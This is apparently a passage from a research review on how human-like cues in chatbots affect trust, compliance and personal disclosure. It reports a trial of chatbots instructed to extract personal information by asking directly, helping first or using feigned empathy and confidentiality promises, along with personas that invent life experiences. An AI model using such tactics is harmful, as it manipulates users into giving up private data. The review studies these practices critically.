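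Human-like cues might matter more to people who are unsure of themselves. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa (2026) gave 108 people advice on four moral dilemmas from a chatbot that was warm, was neutral or treated the dilemma as a shared problem. The chatbot's style had no overall effect on how far people moved towards the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people with low initial confidence moved further when the chatbot was warm. But participants barely noticed any difference between the styles, so neither result is good evidence about the effect of warmth.

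The idea is still plausible. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier experiments in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but more readily on uncertain ones such as judging emotions. A proper test would measure confidence before giving advice, as Oleksa did, but would use styles that people can tell apart and enough participants to compare confident people with unsure ones. It should also vary the difficulty of the questions, because people who lack confidence may just know less and have good reason to take advice.

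### Doing what a chatbot asks

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) tested whether human-like wording makes people more likely to do what a chatbot asks. The chatbot asked users for feedback on its service. They agreed more often when it used more human-like language, and also when it had first made a smaller request, a sales technique known as the foot in the door. The researchers attributed the effect of the language to a stronger feeling of social presence. The study was done before language models were common in customer service.

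This is evidence that a persona can affect compliance, but the request took users only a minute or two. People might respond differently to a request for money.

In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot's request for a donation with 76 students at an American university. The chatbot represented an animal rescue charity. In one version, it had a robot avatar, introduced itself as Benji, and said it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. In the other version, it had no name or history. A researcher in another room typed its replies from a script. Participants had learned that they would enter a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of the money they would donate.

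The named chatbot did not raise more money, and its name and backstory made attitudes towards it worse. The donation result is weak evidence, because about 82% of participants offered the full $10 and could not have offered more. Participants were also promising money from a raffle they would probably not win, which is easier than giving away money they already had. Novozhilova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving a chatbot a name did increase donations, so it remains unclear whether a name has this effect.

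The closest test with a language model is in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), where people discussed a donation with a language model or a human adviser, or received no advice. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the three groups, so stated trust and behaviour diverged, as they did with the advice about countries.

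The experiment compared a model with human advisers and did not vary the model's persona. Human advice made no difference to donations either, so the result does not show that people resist machines in particular. Participants may have had settled views about giving that a short conversation with anyone would not change. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person, which also makes the comparison less clear.

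Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Adam and colleagues with a language model. A replication would need a request that a fair number of people refuse, such as giving up part of a payment they have already received. The request would also need the same wording in both versions, so that a friendlier persona could not also make a better argument. In the trust game by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people risked real money and human-like cues did not affect how much they risked, but the chatbot did not ask them for anything.

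### How much deference is too much

*The Decision to Verify* defines overreliance as accepting wrong AI answers and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. These definitions are easy to apply in an experiment, where researchers know the answers in advance. But a user who relies on a source that is nearly always right will sometimes accept a mistake without being careless. Degachi and colleagues' standard allows for this, because it counts reliance as appropriate when it matches the system's actual abilities.

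The difference between the two standards can be large. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, some participants had a single AI adviser, which was right in 70% of the fifty cases. Among those who predicted dating decisions, median accuracy after advice was about 64%. They would have done better by copying the adviser every time, but they would then have accepted all fifteen of its mistakes.

In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, by contrast, the advice was about as accurate as the participants' own answers. Switching barely changed average accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. A switching rate of 58% alone therefore cannot show whether people deferred too much.

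Tsuchiya and Baba avoid this problem by separately measuring how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. For income, unanimity in the plain panel of three led people to correct more of their own mistakes but also to adopt more of the panel's. They gave up wrong answers 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was divided, and they kept correct answers 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a divided one.

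A human-like cue is likely to have a similar effect on both correct and wrong answers, because a name or a warm tone does not indicate whether a particular answer is right. Suppose that a warmer tone makes people accept ten percentage points more of a chatbot's answers, correct or not. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, people would accept 95 more correct answers and five more wrong ones out of every thousand. If it is wrong half the time, like the one in *The Decision to Verify*, they would accept fifty more of each. Experiments with so many planted errors are useful for detecting deference, but they exaggerate the harm that deference would do with a more accurate system.

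The harm also depends on the subject. Five more wrong answers about films hardly matter, but five more wrong drug doses could outweigh the benefit of 95 correct ones. The chatbot's accuracy may also change with its tone, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them wrong more often. If so, users would need to be more sceptical of a friendlier chatbot.

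## Whether people tell a human-like machine more about themselves

When someone shares something personal, people often share something in return. If they do the same with machines, they should disclose more to a chatbot that seems human and says something personal first. But human-like cues could also make users fear judgement, which would make them more guarded. Both predictions have some experimental support, though few experiments have measured what people revealed rather than how much they wrote or how comfortable they felt.

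### When the computer discloses first

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested reciprocity with a computer that interviewed people in plain text. Nass and Moon describe the procedure in *Machines and Mindlessness*. In one version the computer only asked questions, and in another it introduced each question with a related fact about itself. For example, it might mention that it looked like most other computers on campus, and then ask what the person disliked about their own appearance. It never called itself "I" or claimed to have feelings.

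People gave more intimate answers when the computer had disclosed something first. They also revealed more when the questions moved gradually from impersonal topics to personal ones. The computer had hardly any human-like features, so these results fit the media equation well but are little evidence on whether people would have revealed more to a more human-like machine. The computer's statements may also have worked without making people feel obliged to reciprocate, since a frank remark before a question shows people what sort of answer is welcome.

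No one seems to have repeated Moon's procedure directly. Park, Lee and Yoon, at Yonsei University, ran a conceptual replication with an on-screen agent. They varied how intimate the agent's statements about itself were and how many it made. More intimate statements led people to give more intimate answers, and more statements led them to disclose more. But people liked and trusted the agent less when its statements were more intimate. They also expected to become closer in the long run to an agent that made general remarks than to one that made intimate ones.

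Disclosure rose here even though trust fell, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that a cue increases disclosure by increasing trust. People may have felt obliged to match the agent's openness even though they found it off-putting, as they might with a stranger who shares too much.

A language model can go further than Moon's computer and invent a life story to suit each user. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, tested this with 210 people and kept 170 in the analysis. Each person first told a chatbot based on GPT-4o about a work or career worry. For one group, the system then wrote five fictional characters who had faced a similar problem, such as a 26-year-old computer science graduate struggling to get into AI research, and the user picked one to talk to. The second group's chatbot had no persona but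 could make brief, generic statements like "I've felt that too". The third group's chatbot had neither a persona nor instructions to disclose anything.

Users felt more rapport with the matched persona than with either alternative. The difference was clearest in how relevant they found the conversation and how much of a bond they felt. Generic statements were little better than none. Some of the matched persona's advantage may come from choice, because only users in that group picked their partner.

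To study disclosure, Oh and colleagues had a language model score how personal each message was. With the matched persona, 62% of users' replies to the chatbot's deeply personal messages were also deeply personal, compared with 25% of their replies to its other messages. With generic statements, the figures were 43% and 45%, so there was no sign of reciprocity.

The persona may have had more effect on when people opened up than on how often they did. The 62% does not show that it increased disclosure overall, because the chatbot's personal messages were not assigned at random, and a conversation that has already turned personal tends to produce personal messages on both sides. The 25% is also lower than the 38% of replies that were deeply personal in the group with no persona and no self-disclosure. Users of the matched persona would have disclosed more often than that group only if over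 a third of the persona's messages were deeply personal, and more often than the group that got generic statements only if about half were.

Matching also requires the user to disclose something first, because the system builds the character from what the user has already said. Such a technique would matter most for people who are reluctant to disclose, but Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cater for them.

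How much a chatbot can disclose about itself without putting people off may depend on whether it looks human. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, had 193 students go through a scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences and emotions. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it disclosed a little, and less close if it described deep emotions. When it looked human, ratings generally rose with the depth of its disclosures. The students did not judge the deeper disclosures more inappropriate, so inappropriateness can't easily explain why they felt less close to the machine-like counsellor. These are all ratings of the counsellor, though, and if the Korean result is right, people can think less of an agent and still tell it more.

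### The interviewer and the person behind it

The best-known test of fear of judgement is a 2014 experiment led by Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California. People talked to an animated woman on a screen, who nodded, smiled and made sympathetic remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". After some small talk, she asked about symptoms of psychological distress, with questions like "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?" The experimenters told some participants that the interviewer was an automated system. They told others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the interviewer said. Regardless of what participants were told, a program ran some of the sessions and a person ran the rest.

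An experiment covered by Medical Xpress (2014) found that people who thought their interviewer was automated showed sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The article also reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing them, but the experiment could not establish this because it had no independent record of symptoms to check their answers against.

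*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper, reports the questionnaire results. Fear of being judged averaged 16.5 among people who believed the interviewer was automated and 18.6 among those who believed a person was operating it. The paper gives an effect size (d) of 0.75, but its other statistics imply about 0.4. People who believed the interviewer was automated also seemed less concerned with making a good impression (d = 0.37). Whether a person or a program was actually in control made no difference to either score.

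These results are fragile. The p values were 0.03 and 0.05, and Gratch and colleagues excluded more than a third of their 239 participants, some for answering incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. Removing people after random assignment can make the two groups no longer comparable.

Both groups saw the same face, heard the same voice and received the same kind of sympathy, so the experiment can't show that human-like cues make people guarded. The two descriptions changed whether participants believed they had an audience. One participant complained that "other people were in the other room listening in", and would have said more without them. Someone who talks freely to a therapist might still object to an unseen stranger watching on video. For designers, the result is, if anything, encouraging about human-like cues, because people who believed the interviewer was automated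 felt less afraid despite its face and manner.

### The same partner under two labels

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) told some participants that they were chatting online with a chatbot and others that they were chatting with a person, without suggesting that anyone else was listening. The partner was always human. Participants discussed either something that was troubling them or their schedule for the day. According to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, which Ho wrote, people disclosed as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person, and talking about their feelings did them as much good with either one.

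*Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the experiment had 98 participants. With participants split between two labels, the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for either partner. The results in a Stanford dissertation by Ho (2018) are also less clear-cut than the published summary. The dissertation found that disclosure behaviour and later well-being did depend on who the partner was said to be.

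*Digital Confessions* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 286 people, that also found no difference in how intimate people rated their disclosures to a chatbot or a human. They feared the chatbot's judgement less but trusted the human more. Only perceived anonymity had a direct effect on how intimate their disclosures were. Fear of judgement and trust did not, so the result doesn't seem to come from those two differences cancelling out.

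More recent work has found that people disclose more to a chatbot when it is introduced as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults each had two conversations with the same chatbot. The researchers introduced it once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant, in random order. It followed the same script both times, with questions about physical health, work, social life and personal goals.

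People wrote more to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and attributed more of a mind to it. But they used more emotional language with Chatbot D12 and rated it as slightly friendlier, and they did not trust either one significantly more than the other. Whether the human label increased disclosure therefore depends on how disclosure is defined.

Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that the introduction was enough even if participants didn't believe it. That is possible, and it would fit Nass and Moon's idea of mindlessness. But participants met both partners in succession, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing and may have played along by treating Sam as a person. The study also had only 22 participants and at least eight outcomes, so the pattern needs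 to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A much larger study separated the label from the content. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two linked experiments with 492 students in Germany. Participants and a partner took turns answering the same questions, in a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google language model, playing fictional students. Some participants answered small-talk questions, and others answered deeper ones, such as about their most treasured memory.

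In the first experiment, everyone believed that the partner was human. After the deeper questions, people felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale, d of about 0.36). There was no significant difference after small talk. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants used slightly more of these words when replying to it (p = 0.049). This resembles Moon's reciprocity, but the same caution applies because the result is so close to the significance threshold. The result also rests on only six sets of AI answers and six sets of human ones.

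The second experiment used only the deeper questions and told some participants that their partner was an AI. The label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, regardless of who had written the answers. People also wrote less, about 182 words in total compared with 198. But under both labels, about 34% of their words concerned themselves, their feelings or other people. With more than 160 people per label, any difference in that share is unlikely to be larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

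The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that the AI's lead disappeared under the AI label, where people felt about equally close to both sources. However, the test of whether the label changed the size of the lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so the "only" is plausible but not established.

### False labels and open personas

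Telling people that a chatbot is human changes what they expect to happen to their words, because a person may remember what they say, disapprove of it, worry about it or repeat it. Giving an openly artificial chatbot a name or a sympathetic manner changes how the conversation feels but doesn't change most of those expectations. The two treatments could have opposite effects on disclosure. Both may make people try harder, but believing that the listener is human may also make them feel more exposed, while a friendly persona might let them keep feeling that nobody is judging them. An experiment that falsely labels a chatbot as human therefore can't estimate the effect of a persona.

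Such experiments are better suited to showing what happens when users learn they are talking to a machine. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and New York requires such notices at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Judging by the second experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, such a notice might make users write a little less and feel less close to the chatbot, without making what they write less personal.

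A persona that is openly labelled as artificial can still make false claims about itself. Oh and colleagues generated openly artificial characters, yet their example of a reply is "I remember feeling overwhelmed at my own job a few years ago", which refers to a job that never existed. A user may know this and still respond as if the experience were shared. Oh and colleagues warn that in mental health or medical settings, such invented empathy could lead people to trust a chatbot too much or put off seeking professional help.

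Evidence on openly artificial systems is thinner and mixed. Schlögl (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of*, reports that people gave longer and deeper answers to a chatbot with a human-like picture, above all when it asked about their fears. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a counselling chatbot to which people disclosed less when it had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality. A picture can apparently increase or reduce disclosure, but two studies with different pictures and questions are not enough to show when it does either.

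The effect of conversational style is a little clearer for health questions. In *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, Cox (2024) had 156 people discuss flossing with either a formal or a casual chatbot. Those who did not floss every day, and so had a lapse to admit, gave more specific and usable answers to the formal one. In another of Cox's experiments, 187 people considered giving personal details to a chatbot that helped them find life insurance. When it asked for their medical history, they found the formal style more competent and appropriate.

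This result seems to favor the less human-like chatbot, since a casual manner is more human-like by most definitions. But a dentist or an insurance adviser would also normally ask questions formally, so people may have been responding to a style that suited the role. In that case, the relevant comparison is between two kinds of person, not between a person and a machine. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, by contrast, users revealed more to the engaging voice than to the formal one, but those conversations were not medical interviews.

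### Topic, judgement and measurement

Faust and Artstein's *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* is also relevant to why these results disagree. It compared screening interviews for psychological distress conducted by a human with ones conducted by an animated character that a human controlled. People talked substantially less to the character and filled twice as many pauses with sounds such as "um". The table lists this study with the experiments on labels.

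| Experiment | What people discussed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Psychological symptoms | Fear of judgement | Less fear if supposedly automated |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Feelings or the day's schedule | Disclosure in the chat | No difference |
| *Digital Confessions* | Intimate information | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Health, work, social life, goals | Words written | More to the supposed human |
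| Kleinert and colleagues | Memories, friendship and similar | Words written | More to the supposed human |
| The same | The same | Share of personal words | No difference |
| Faust and Artstein | Psychological distress | Amount of speech | More to the human |

The sensitivity of the topic explains part of the pattern. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies by Weisband and Kiesler (1996), which found that people disclose more on computer forms than by traditional methods, and that the difference is largest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. The interviews in *It's Only a Computer* asked about symptoms that many people would rather hide. Users of Sam and Chatbot D12 were asked much milder questions, and they disclosed more to the supposed human.

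However, a topic can be intimate without being shameful. Nobody expects to lose face by describing a treasured memory, for example. Most of the null results come from conversations that were emotional but not discreditable, so people had little reason to fear judgement. Faust and Artstein's result is harder to explain this way, because their interviews covered distress and people still said more to the human. Schlögl's result about fears also goes against this explanation. No experiment described here varied both the label and the shamefulness of the topic, which a proper test would need to do.

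People seem to fear judgement less with a machine. Two experiments found this with different partners and questionnaires. It is much less certain that lower fear leads people to reveal more, since in *Digital Confessions* it did not. The direct effect of anonymity in that experiment suggests another reading of Lucas's interviews, that people care more about who will find out than about how human the interviewer seems. If so, a chatbot's privacy settings, or its instructions to ask for personal data, could matter more than how human it looks.

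Differences in what the studies measured best explain why their results disagree. In all three comparisons that counted words, people said more to a human or supposed human, as they had in Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment. When researchers measured how personal the content was, labelling the partner as human or machine usually made no difference. The machine had a clear advantage only in how safe people felt and how willing to disclose they appeared.

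Word counts probably reflect effort and politeness as much as openness. The eight words "I drink a bottle of wine a night" reveal more than a page about a holiday. The share of personal words is not a much better measure of disclosure, because it counts "I", "my" and "friend" whether or not the sentence contains anything private. A person could tell a machine something more private in fewer words, and a study that counts words would record less disclosure.

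Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about things they can check, such as missed loan payments or uncollected prescriptions. With participants' consent, they would look up the records afterwards to see how much each person had left out. All participants would know they were talking to a chatbot. The experiment would vary the chatbot's persona independently of whether a member of staff was going to read the conversation, to separate the effect of a friendly manner from that of a human audience.

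## Chatbots designed to collect personal information, and what real chat logs show

A company or a fraudster could instruct a chatbot to collect personal information, and a sympathetic manner might make it better at this. Most experiments on disclosure use chatbots without this purpose, but *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a randomised trial with 502 people. Each participant talked to one of twelve chatbots, created by giving each of three language models four different sets of instructions.

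### Four strategies

The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation, while the help-first chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking. The empathetic chatbot also helped first, but it expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality. The stories gave users something to reciprocate, much as Moon's computer did by sharing facts about itself.

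Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about anything. Afterwards they rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and the risk to their privacy. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Its results closely matched a human coder's on a sample of sixty conversations.

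The table gives the statistically significant differences between the strategies, with the three models combined.

| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Lower than direct and help-first | Higher than direct and help-first |
| Direct | More than ordinary and empathetic | Higher than ordinary and empathetic | Lower than ordinary and empathetic |
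| Help-first | More than ordinary and empathetic | Higher than ordinary and empathetic | Lower than ordinary |
| Empathetic | More than ordinary, less than direct and help-first | Lower than direct and help-first | Higher than direct |

Zhan and colleagues charted the amounts disclosed without reporting averages, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions. The direct and help-first chatbots collected similar amounts, perhaps because the direct one, without being told to, answered the user's request before asking for personal information in 54% of its conversations.

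### What the empathetic manner changed

The paper's abstract describes the social strategy as the most effective. The empathetic chatbot did collect far more personal information than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one hardly ever asked for any, so that comparison combines the effect of asking with the effect of asking sympathetically. Isolating the effect of the sympathetic manner requires comparing the empathetic chatbot with the two others that asked, which did so about as often. The help-first chatbot is the closest match, because it followed the same steps without the sympathy. People disclosed less to the empathetic chatbot than to either of these two.

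The empathetic manner did make people feel safer and, apparently, behave more honestly. Users of the direct and help-first chatbots were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information. Zhan and colleagues were able to check the reports of 61 people against details those participants had given to the recruitment company, and found that 57 had told the truth about whether they had lied to the chatbot. Of the 40 confirmed cases of false data, 33 involved the direct and help-first chatbots and four involved the empathetic one.

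False details also complicate the main result, because the program counted a made-up name as a disclosure. The direct and help-first chatbots may therefore have a smaller lead in true information than in the counts, or no lead at all. The trial can't settle this because the recruitment records covered only basic facts such as age and country.

The trial also can't show that sympathy made people feel safer, because the empathetic chatbot promised confidentiality, and a plain machine that made the same promise might also have seemed less risky. The empathetic chatbot's questions were more relevant too. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs expected the help-first chatbot to ask about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. Participants complained about such abrupt questions from the direct and help-first chatbots but not from the empathetic one. However, a few found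 its stories about other people "inauthentic", and one told it that it was just an AI and didn't need the information.

People trusted the empathetic chatbot more than the direct one but disclosed less to it. In the experiment at Yonsei University, too, more trust did not mean more disclosure.

How persistently a chatbot asks may matter more than how much people trust it. The largest of the three models collected more personal information than the two smaller ones, and it tended to ask several questions at once. People thought it asked for too much, but they did not trust it less or consider it riskier. The model that collected the least information often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. The models also differed in how well they conversed, so the number of questions may not fully explain the results.

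### Comparison with a web form

Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people to find out how much they would disclose without a conversation. They expected to use a chatbot, but first saw a page inviting them to provide information about themselves for a more personal experience. They could skip the page with one click. Those who accepted saw fields for details such as age, income and religion, and a box for anything else.

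Only 12 of the 50 disclosed anything. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people gave personal information to the help-first chatbot, and 40 of 43 gave it to the empathetic one. People also gave fuller answers in conversation than on the form. Someone who asked the empathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to describe how the couple had met and to say that their mother opposed the marriage. The form's open box drew three short remarks, one about liking country music.

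A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that many people who would skip a form will answer personal questions in a chat. But the gap is not evidence that human-like warmth makes the difference, because the help-first chatbot did just as well without it. Conversation alone isn't enough either, since the ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing.

The comparison also favoured the chatbots. The form was marked as entirely optional and asked once, while a chatbot could ask repeatedly during a conversation that participants had agreed to have. A single personal detail anywhere in that conversation counted as disclosure. People seeking advice also have a reason to describe their situation, unlike people filling in a form before a chat. Zhan and colleagues chose the two chatbots that had collected the most personal information, and they recruited the 50 form users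 separately instead of randomly assigning them alongside the other participants.

### What ChatGPT users reveal

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday conversations outside experiments, where the chatbot usually has no instructions to extract personal data. The study paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. The requests relied on European data protection law, which lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them. The analysis covers about 756,000 turns between January 2023 and October 2025, where a turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply.

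Most participants presumably wrote these messages without expecting a researcher to read them, which is a major advantage over an experiment. But they were all fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. People with the most to hide may also have declined to take part or deleted conversations first, so the logs may understate how much people disclose.

Users revealed personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. The most common kinds were:

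| Kind of personal data | Reported share of turns |
|---|---|
| Location | 12.9% |
| Family and friends | 12.8% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Business or projects | 11.5% |
| Personal views and feelings | 10.7% |

These five shares add up to almost 60%, but only 22% of turns are said to contain any personal data. If the shares are percentages of all turns, turns with personal data must contain nearly three of the five kinds on average. It seems more likely that they are percentages of something else, such as all disclosures, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures.

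The overall rate is also uncertain because a language model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. Its labels for personal data were 79% accurate when checked against human judgements. If that figure measures only whether personal data was present, GPT-4o was barely more accurate than always answering "none", which would be right about 78% of the time.

GPT-4o also classified turns by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18–20% of adviser and assistant turns. Because only 14% of all turns were companion turns, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the turns with personal data came from people seeking advice or getting a task done. More than half of the conversations about job applications and drafting emails contained personal data, probably because tasks such as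 writing a CV usually require it.

The share of participants who revealed something personal in a given month rose from 60–70% in the early months to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The kinds of data they revealed also became more varied. Karnam and colleagues suggest that this may reflect growing trust.

More frequent use could produce the same trend without any change in trust. If every conversation had a 35% chance of containing something personal, someone who had three conversations a month would have a 73% chance of disclosing something that month, and someone who had six would have a 92% chance. People also began to use ChatGPT for a wider range of topics. The share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o than with its predecessor, while the share about programming was half as large.

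### Why logs cannot show what caused the disclosure

Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's replies that were human-like, meaning that they used "I", expressed feelings or tried to build a relationship, rose from about 30% to 60%. Users revealed personal data in 26% of turns in which the chatbot behaved this way, compared with 20% of other turns. The human-like replies may have led users to reveal more, but this difference alone doesn't show that they did.

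The order of events is a problem for that conclusion. Each turn consists of a user's message followed by the reply, so a human-like reply cannot have caused a disclosure in the same turn. The disclosure may instead have prompted the human-like reply. For example, a user who writes about a bereavement will probably get an answer such as "I'm so sorry", which counts as human-like.

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) shows that this influence can last. The researchers had language models talk to simulated users whose earlier messages varied in how personal they were, then compared the models' replies when the current message was the same. After a series of increasingly personal messages, there were 38 differences in the models' behaviour compared with conversations that had stayed impersonal. Thirty of these were still detectable four impersonal messages later, although they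 had weakened. In one case, a simulated student who had mentioned panic attacks later needed to find the instructions for a project, and the model still advised on what to do if the search set off another attack.

The experiment involved no real people, so it can't show whether such replies lead users to disclose more. It does show why looking only at the messages after a human-like reply wouldn't solve the problem. An earlier disclosure could have prompted both the reply and the next disclosure. Kwok and colleagues point out that the depth, length, topic and order of disclosures tend to vary together in natural conversations, which makes their effects hard to separate.

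The link with companion-like use has similar weaknesses. Roleplay and mental health together made up about two thirds of companion conversations. People who want to discuss their mental health will reveal personal things however the chatbot behaves, and some of the "personal data" in roleplay may belong to an invented character. The labels may also overlap. GPT-4o classified how the user was treating ChatGPT based on the whole conversation, so a confession of loneliness could count both as personal data and as a sign of companionship.

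About 35% of spoken turns were companion-like, compared with 14% of other turns. Karnam and colleagues suggest that speech makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner, but people who want company may prefer to talk. In the randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, the text group disclosed the most.

The logs are somewhat more informative about chatbots' questions. ChatGPT increasingly ended its replies with a suggestion or a request for more information. About 60% of the conversations in which users went along with one contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which users ignored them. This fits the trial by Zhan and colleagues, in which chatbots that asked for personal information collected far more of it. But part of the link is true by definition, because giving ChatGPT information it had requested counted as going along.

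Researchers sometimes credit human-like warmth without measuring it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information. Zaman and Hoque attribute the high rate to users forming one-sided relationships with an empathetic chatbot, but they had removed the chatbot's replies before the analysis, so they could not compare warm conversations with cold ones. They point out that many people in these countries have poor access to doctors, which would be reason enough to describe symptoms to a chatbot.

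### What a conversation gives away

Counting what people type can understate how much a conversation reveals, because a reader may infer more than the user states. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) measured this with 240 simulated conversations. One language model played a person whose background came from a US national health survey, and another acted as the chatbot. A model given only the conversation then tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and whether they had received counselling.

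It recovered 33% of the average profile with its first guesses, and 41% if any of three guesses counted. The second figure is somewhat generous because one of the facts, level of distress, had only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one. The conversations were about mental health, so it is not very surprising that all but one revealed at least one sensitive fact about it.

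The simulated conversations revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, almost the same number as real counselling sessions, but the facts revealed were different. The severity of a person's depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can infer unstated facts than of how often real users expose any particular fact. Wang and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's manner, so their results don't show whether warmth increases exposure.

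### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory feature can save what a user discloses in one conversation as a note for later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from the histories of 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being explicitly asked, which OpenAI's documentation says it may do with information that could be useful later.

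About 28% of the notes contained personal data, and 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as health or religion, though the two groups may overlap. ChatGPT had stored health details about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. The notes can be intimate. One recorded that the user feared failure, particularly over major career decisions.

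These 80 people were among the donors studied by Karnam and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how much people disclose. Zaman and Hoque's participants were different people in different countries, and ChatGPT had saved 95% of their 7,051 notes without an explicit request. Both teams identified requests mainly by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably not enough to change the result much.

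Zaman and Hoque's figures only partly support their further claim that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. Health information appeared in 41% of the notes, about twice its share of conversations, but most of it was background such as age or occupation. The share posing a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6% for both notes and conversations, so memory did not make the content riskier on average. It did, however, carry sensitive details beyond the conversations in which users had mentioned them. Neither audit covers the system OpenAI introduced in 2026, which builds up its memory from many conversations in the background.

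### Privacy notices and tools inside the chat

A warning that appears before a message is sent could prevent some of this information from reaching the chatbot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a warning panel in a copy of the ChatGPT interface. When a user tried to send personal details such as a name or date of birth, the panel highlighted them. The user could then replace them with a label, a false value or something less specific, or send the message unchanged.

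Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a contract. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no concern for privacy and none anonymised anything. In the second session, nine tried to send sensitive information and saw the panel's warning. Three of them anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent everything unchanged. Four students also began removing details before pressing send.

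The panel therefore seems to have changed what most of the students sent. But the session with the panel always came second, so practice may have contributed. Ten students are also too few to estimate the size of the effect among other users. The researchers supplied the emails and contracts, so nearly all the personal data belonged to invented people. Students might protect their own details more carefully, or they might be more reluctant to remove details that would get them a better answer. Several kept information because they thought the chatbot needed it.

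Convenience also seems to have mattered. One student said they would not normally anonymise anything but did so because the panel made it easy. Only one student went looking for sensitive information that the panel had not flagged. Four others noticed such information, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. A tool that catches only some kinds of data could therefore give users a false sense of security.

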